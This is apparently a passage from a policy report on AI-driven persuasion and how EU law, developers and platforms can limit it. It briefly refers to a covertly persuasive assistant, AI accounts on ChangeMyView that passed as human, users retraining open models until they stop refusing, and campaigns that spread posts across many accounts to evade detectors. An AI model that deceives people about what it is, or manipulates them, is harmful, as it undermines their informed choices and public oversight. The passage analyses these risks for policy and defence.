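Most of the counterarguments in persuasion experiments would fall outside the main ban. A campaign's chatbot that openly argues against a tram line doesn't deceive anyone about its purpose, even if it is selective with facts. The secretly persuasive assistant in the eight-week experiment is a harder case, because the concealment might count as deceptive. But a regulator would also have to show that the assistant changed somebody's decision and that significant harm was likely, which would be very difficult with an average effect so close to zero. The ban is much better suited to a chatbot that persuades a lonely pensioner to hand over their savings than to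 one that slightly shifts the opinions of a million voters.

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A campaign with one editor could therefore publish model-written articles without a label.

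The Act also classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Under the version adopted in 2024, both the disclosure duties and these high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and giving systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks.

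Disclosure of AI use would have exposed the Zurich accounts on ChangeMyView, which depended on passing as people. It does less to limit arguments that persuade on their merits, since labelling a chatbot as an AI has often made little difference to how persuasive it is.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, which explains why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's documents. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign, but the law requires these developers to assess systemic risks whether or not they sign. The code leaves developers to work out much of the testing themselves, and OpenAI's "exploratory" entry shows how limited that testing can be.

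### Models on other people's computers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its rules by reading requests, closing accounts and changing the instructions that every conversation starts with. None of this works once someone has downloaded the model. The developer doesn't see the conversations, and the user can delete an instruction to be accurate or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer also can't take the files back, as the withdrawal of WizardLM-2 showed.

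Testing before release is the developer's last chance to act on an open-weight model. This is a serious weakness in OpenAI's preference for monitoring models after release, because the company released open-weight models in August 2025. A licence can forbid manipulation, but the developer has to find out who broke it.

The law applies more widely than a company's terms. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its requirements, but not from the ban on manipulation or the disclosure duties. Someone in Lisbon who runs a covert campaign with a downloaded model is still breaking the law if the campaign meets the conditions. Someone outside Europe may be breaking it too, but a regulator would have trouble identifying them, let alone collecting a fine.

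Readers can use protective tools no matter who runs the manipulative model. A warden needs only the text of the conversation, and a second chatbot can argue against a claim from any source. But people have to switch these tools on, and those who need them most may see no reason to.

### What platforms can still do

Covert campaigns usually need websites they don't control to reach people. A social network can see when an account was created, how often it posts, and whether dozens of others make the same argument within an hour, even though it can't inspect the model behind the account. It can limit new accounts, require labels and remove networks of fake accounts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate.

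Detecting individual comments is less promising than it sounds, even though a simple program could recognise model-written replies on ChangeMyView very reliably. Take an invented forum with 100,000 comments, of which covert AI accounts wrote 1,000. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of human comments would flag

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 99,000 = 950 + 1,980 = 2,930 comments.

Only about a third of the comments a detector flagged would be from AI accounts, so deleting them all would remove about two comments by people for every one from an AI account. Judging an account by all its posts would reduce such mistakes, but it also gives campaigns a reason to use many accounts that each post rarely.

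A campaign that puts a chatbot on its own website avoids most of these checks, because it needs a platform only for the advertisements that bring people there.
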